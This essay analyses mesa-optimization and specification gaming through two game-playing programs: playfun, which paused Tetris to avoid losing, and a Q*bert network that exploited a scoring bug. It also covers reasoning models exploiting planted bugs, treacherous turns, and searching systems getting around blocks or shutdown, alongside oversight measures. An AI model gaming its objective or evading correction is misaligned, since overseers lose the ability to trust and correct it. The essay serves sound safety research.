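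As one remedy, Hubinger and colleagues suggest writing the search by hand, which could reduce the benefit of a hidden search and let developers train the objective directly. Murphy's system comes close to this, since Murphy wrote the search by hand and Learnfun worked out the objective from a recording. Hubinger and colleagues also warn that a learned objective may be wrong in situations unlike the training data. The Tetris pause is a good example if the usual explanation is right. Timers rose throughout Murphy's recording while Murphy made progress, but in a paused game they rose without any progress.

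### When training might produce a search

A simple model in the same paper shows when training might favour a network that searches. It measures optimization in bits, where each bit halves the number of remaining candidates. Training has P bits to spend. Producing a network that can do x bits of search at run time uses up f(x) of them. The rest go into ready-made responses, but training has to divide them among N situations, each of which needs a completely different response. The run-time search can put all its x bits into the situation at hand. Each situation therefore gets

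(P − f(x)) / N + x

bits. Suppose P is 1,000 and f(x) is x²:

| Situations (N) | Best x | Bits per situation with search | Bits per situation without search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 1,000.25 | 1,000 |
| 10 | 5 | 102.5 | 100 |
| 50 | 25 | 32.5 | 20 |

With one situation, searching adds almost nothing. With 50, it supplies 25 of the 32.5 bits.

The Q*bert training was close to the first row. Every game began on the same level, and only the number of idle moves varied, so ready-made responses could work well. By contrast, the Sokoban network that Taufeeque and colleagues described as a mesa-optimizer had trained on many different mazes. Hubinger and colleagues call their model's assumptions questionable, and the solutions to real situations usually overlap, which makes ready-made responses more useful than they are in the model.

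They also expect a network's design to matter. Memory helps because it lets a network continue a calculation from one step to the next, which the Q*bert network couldn't do. Training also has to reach the search algorithm through small improvements, but a partly formed search algorithm may not perform any better than having none.

### One path or many

*Selection vs Control* (Demski, 2019) argues that the word "optimizer" covers two different things. A selection process can try any of its options, find out how good each one is, and output only the best. A control process gets one path, and each choice affects which choices it will have later. A heat-seeking missile, for example, steers by its sensors and can't go back to try a different turn.

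A controller doesn't have to search. A thermostat turns the heater on when the room is too cold, and comparing a thousand heating patterns would not improve on that. Plants do complicated things in complicated surroundings, though no part of a plant seems to represent a target. A guided missile may predict where its target is going and calculate a course from a formula, without comparing alternative courses. Hubinger and colleagues' definition excludes all of these.

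Chess programs combine control with selection, because each game follows a single path but the program chooses its moves by search. Demski calls this the best known way to build very powerful controllers, but suspects that systems become "agent-like" somewhere before that stage. The Q*bert network is a controller that probably doesn't search. It reacts to the screen and can't take back a hop.

### The movie as the product

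Playfun resembles a chess program, except that it can take back moves. It restores a save state after every rollout, so Mario's deaths in rollouts don't carry over, and when it backtracks, it can replace moves it had already added to its output. As Murphy describes it, this output is a movie file containing the inputs the program rates best. Playfun tries many options and outputs one of them, which is selection in Demski's sense.

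Playfun mixes selection with control, because it normally goes back only a few hundred frames. A piece stacked badly a minute ago limits all the futures it can try now. Demski allows for such mixtures. Every evaluation uses computing time that a search can't recover, so deciding what to try next is a control problem inside the search.

The movie doesn't search at all, and unlike the Q*bert network, it doesn't even respond to the screen. Side by side, the two projects look much more alike than their usual descriptions suggest:

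| | Murphy | Freiburg group |
|---|---|---|
| What searched | Playfun | The evolution strategy |
| What it searched through | Button presses | Network parameters |
| What it produced | A movie | A network |
| Does the product respond to the screen? | No | Yes |

In both cases, therefore, an optimizer found an exploit by searching, and the resulting product probably does no searching. We see a contrast only when we compare Murphy's search with the Freiburg group's product.

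The searches still differ in timing. Playfun was searching when its Tetris game reached the position in which it paused, so it could take the details of that position into account, whereas the evolution strategy had stopped before the test games began. But this difference applies only to the game in the emulator, where playfun chose the moves as it went along. If someone later replays the movie on a console, all the moves have been chosen before that game starts.

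Demski comes to suspect that selection and control are two ways of analysing a system rather than two kinds of system. We look at a chess program's search to find out how it picks a move, but we treat the program as a controller with one chance to win when we want to know how well it plays. We can analyse Playfun either way too, as long as we say which view we are using.

A machine that acts in the physical world can't avoid being a controller. A cooking robot can't save the state of a kitchen, try different actions and then restore the kitchen. To search, it would have to use a model, and Demski points out that such a search can only be as good as the model. Playfun searched in the game itself, so its exploits were certain to work when it used them. An exploit that a robot found in its model might not work in the physical world.

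### Judging the whole system

*The ground of optimization* (Flint, 2020) defines an optimizing system without specifying which part is the optimizer. Such a system tends to move from a larger set of starting states, the basin of attraction, towards a small set of target states, even if something disturbs it on the way. A ball rolling into a valley is a weak example. Adding a robot that tries to get the ball to the bottom makes the system stronger, because the robot can lift the ball over a barrier. A tree qualifies because it keeps growing after it loses a branch. A bottle with a cap doesn't qualify, because nothing brings back a water molecule that has escaped.

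One of Flint's examples is a short program that calculates the square root of two by repeatedly improving a guess. If someone overwrites the guess halfway through, the later steps correct it. The evolution strategy should behave similarly. If someone slightly scrambled the network during training, later rounds would probably raise its score again, though the network might end up playing differently. Scrambling the finished network would do lasting damage because no later rounds would correct it.

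Playfun, the emulator and the Tetris game together would probably qualify, with the paused game as the target. If someone pressed Start to resume the lost game, pausing would still score better than playing on, so Playfun would pause again as long as it had a few frames left.

Flint says that a feed-forward network that finds faces in pictures is not an optimizing system. The Q*bert network is also feed-forward, but its actions change the next picture it receives, so it could still count as one. Whether it does may depend on the target. The network that found the bug reached nearly a million points from only 8 of 30 starts, so its basin for that target is narrow. The middle network scored almost the same every time, so it looks more robust at earning an ordinary score. A better test of robustness would be to move the player to another cube in the middle of a game.

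Robustness comes in degrees, and Flint thinks the question "is X an optimizer?" won't always have an answer. Asking it can be like asking whether a planet or its star is doing the orbiting.

A reviewer of the post objected that this definition is too broad for thinking about AI risk because it also covers pandemics and runaway global warming, which need very different solutions. The reviewer thought the definition lacked learning, which lets an agent steer many different worlds without knowing in advance which one it is in. Playfun has a little of this generality, since it can play many games, but it needs a recording and an emulator for each.

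### Working out an answer or learning one beforehand

*Selection vs Control* and *The ground of optimization* are mainly about definitions. Beren Millidge, then at the AI company Conjecture, drew a similar distinction in *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization* but also made a prediction about safety. A direct optimizer works out an answer to each new situation when it arises. An amortised optimizer learns beforehand how to map situations to answers, which takes a lot of computation, and then needs little computation to apply what it has learned.

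Playfun is a direct optimizer, and the Q*bert network is an amortised one. They need very different amounts of emulation. Chrabaszcz and colleagues limited training for their "1 hour" results to a billion game frames. Playfun emulates about 680,000 frames for each choice, so a billion frames would cover about 1,470 choices, or four minutes of play. Once trained, the network can keep playing indefinitely without emulating any extra frames.

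Millidge argues that a direct optimizer with enough computing power can act in ways completely unlike its past behaviour. An amortised optimizer is limited by how well its network generalises, so it should stay close to the behaviour in its training data. If that data contains little unsafe behaviour, more computing power should make the system safer, because it will match the data better. Developers can also choose the data, whereas with a purely direct optimizer they control only the objective. Millidge concludes that amortised systems are "likely much safer overall".

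Q*bert fits this argument poorly. The network stayed close to its past behaviour, but that behaviour included exploiting the bug. The evolution strategy had kept whatever scored well, and nobody had assembled a set of good games for the network to learn from.

A comment on Millidge's post makes the same point more generally. Developers often use extra computing power to gather more experience. If that experience includes the exploits that a direct optimizer would have found, the network will learn them. Removing them from the data may be as hard as blocking them in a search. Ecoffet and colleagues could filter the treasure room curse out of Go-Explore's routes because they knew about the bug and could easily detect it.

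Another commenter objected that predicting what is likely in a dataset isn't inherently harmless, since almost any task can be described that way. The commenter thought Millidge was relying on how current networks happen to generalise. Others pointed out that people can build a direct optimizer on top of an amortised one, as in AutoGPT, a program that calls a language model repeatedly to plan and carry out tasks. One doubted that anyone knows what kind of network a direct optimizer needs.

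Millidge accepts some of this, predicting that advanced AI will probably combine the two methods and allowing that direct optimization could develop inside a network. That optimization could happen within a single calculation, or over several if the network can write down partial results and read them later. Reasoning models do write down partial results, and some worked out at run time how to exploit bugs that Roth and colleagues had planted. Such models may have learned most of what they know in training, but they can depart further from it than the Q*bert network can.

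### A search anywhere can be enough

One argument about risk applies equally to both game programs. In this argument, an objective leaves out something people care about, and some process tries many candidates and keeps the ones that score highest. One of those scores well by doing something harmful, and people use it. The chosen candidate doesn't have to search, because the search could have happened in training, in a planner or when developers compared products.

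The Q*bert case supports every part of this argument except the claim about harm. It also shows how developers can add to the effect of training when they choose between trained networks. Someone who wanted the best player and compared only the three networks' average scores would have chosen the one that exploited the bug, without knowing that the bug existed.

Demski likewise thinks that a system could be severely misaligned without searching internally. Such a system probably couldn't plan a "treacherous turn", in which it behaves well until it can get away with behaving badly. The two games provide little evidence about that danger, because neither program had any representation of the people who might switch it off and so couldn't have planned to deceive them.

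### Getting around a new obstacle

The opposing argument concerns what happens after someone notices the exploit and blocks it. A policy that doesn't search has only the responses it learned in training. If those no longer work, it may keep failing in the same way, which gives people time to fix it. A system that is still searching can try alternatives at once. Hubinger and colleagues make this point about mesa-optimizers, which can adjust to a new situation immediately, while training can change them only afterwards. The difference would matter most if people were trying to turn the system off.

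A searching system can also change its behaviour without meeting a new obstacle. Hubinger and colleagues describe a mesa-optimizer whose objective is wrong from the start. At first it finds only a simple strategy, which happens to be what its developers want, so nobody notices the problem. After running for longer, it finds a more complicated strategy that they don't want.

Murphy's experiments support part of this argument. In Bubble Bobble, playfun paused when its options were bad, kept searching, and resumed once it had found a successful attack. But the obstacles were ordinary monsters, and nobody was trying to block an exploit. It is only a prediction that playfun would find another way to delay losing at Tetris if it couldn't press Start. Searching also didn't guarantee success, since Murphy spent thousands of processor-hours on the part of the level with the coin ledge before he corrected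 the objective.

Systems that don't search can also get around obstacles they haven't met. A tree, for example, can grow a new trunk after being cut down. Langosco and colleagues trained CoinRun agents that got past enemies and pits in unfamiliar levels while ignoring the coin they were meant to collect. There is no evidence that these agents searched, though the new levels contained the same kinds of obstacles as the old ones.

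Search probably makes the most difference when an obstacle is unlike anything in training and the system can accurately predict what its actions will do. Playfun's predictions were perfect, which makes it a favourable case for search. Hubinger and colleagues assume that a system that searches will have a coherent objective, but they say it's unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for that.

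### Different repairs

The obvious way to repair playfun is to change its objective. Murphy could read the weights, find the mistake and correct it, and Mario got off the ledge without any improvement to the search. Flint calls a system retargetable if a tiny change gives it a different target, and playfun is highly retargetable. This makes it easy to repair, but an equally small mistake can make it pursue a worse target.

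Developers could also limit the search by having the program try fewer futures, look less far ahead or use fewer buttons, but this would probably remove skill along with the exploits. If all of playfun's futures had ended before a lost Tetris game reset the score, it might never have paused the game, but it would have lost.

The Q*bert network has no list of weights that specifies its goal. To change that goal, its developers would have to change the score, the starting positions or the rules of the training games, and retrain it. They could also test the finished network and refuse to use it. The Freiburg group noticed the blinking platforms by watching the network play.

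Testing works well only if the exploit is common enough to appear in the tests. If a network uses an exploit in 8 of 30 situations, five randomly chosen tests will miss it 21 percent of the time, and ten tests about 4 percent of the time. If it uses the exploit in one situation in a thousand, 30 tests will miss it 97 percent of the time. The Q*bert network has only about 30 possible starts, so someone could watch all of its games, which would be impossible for a system with more varied surroundings.

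Hubinger and colleagues therefore suggest selecting networks by their internal workings as well as their scores. To make hidden search less likely, developers could train each system on a narrow task or penalise networks that need a lot of computation at run time. But if a network learned to search anyway, the penalty might favour a simple substitute objective over the intended one, which would take more computation to pursue.

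Another precaution is to check a search's output before anyone uses it. A person could watch Murphy's whole Tetris movie, see the pause and discard the movie before it was played on a console. If playfun were pressing the buttons in a live game, that person would have to approve its inputs every ten frames. A network is harder to check than a movie because it may act differently in each situation, and the reviewer has to think of those situations first.
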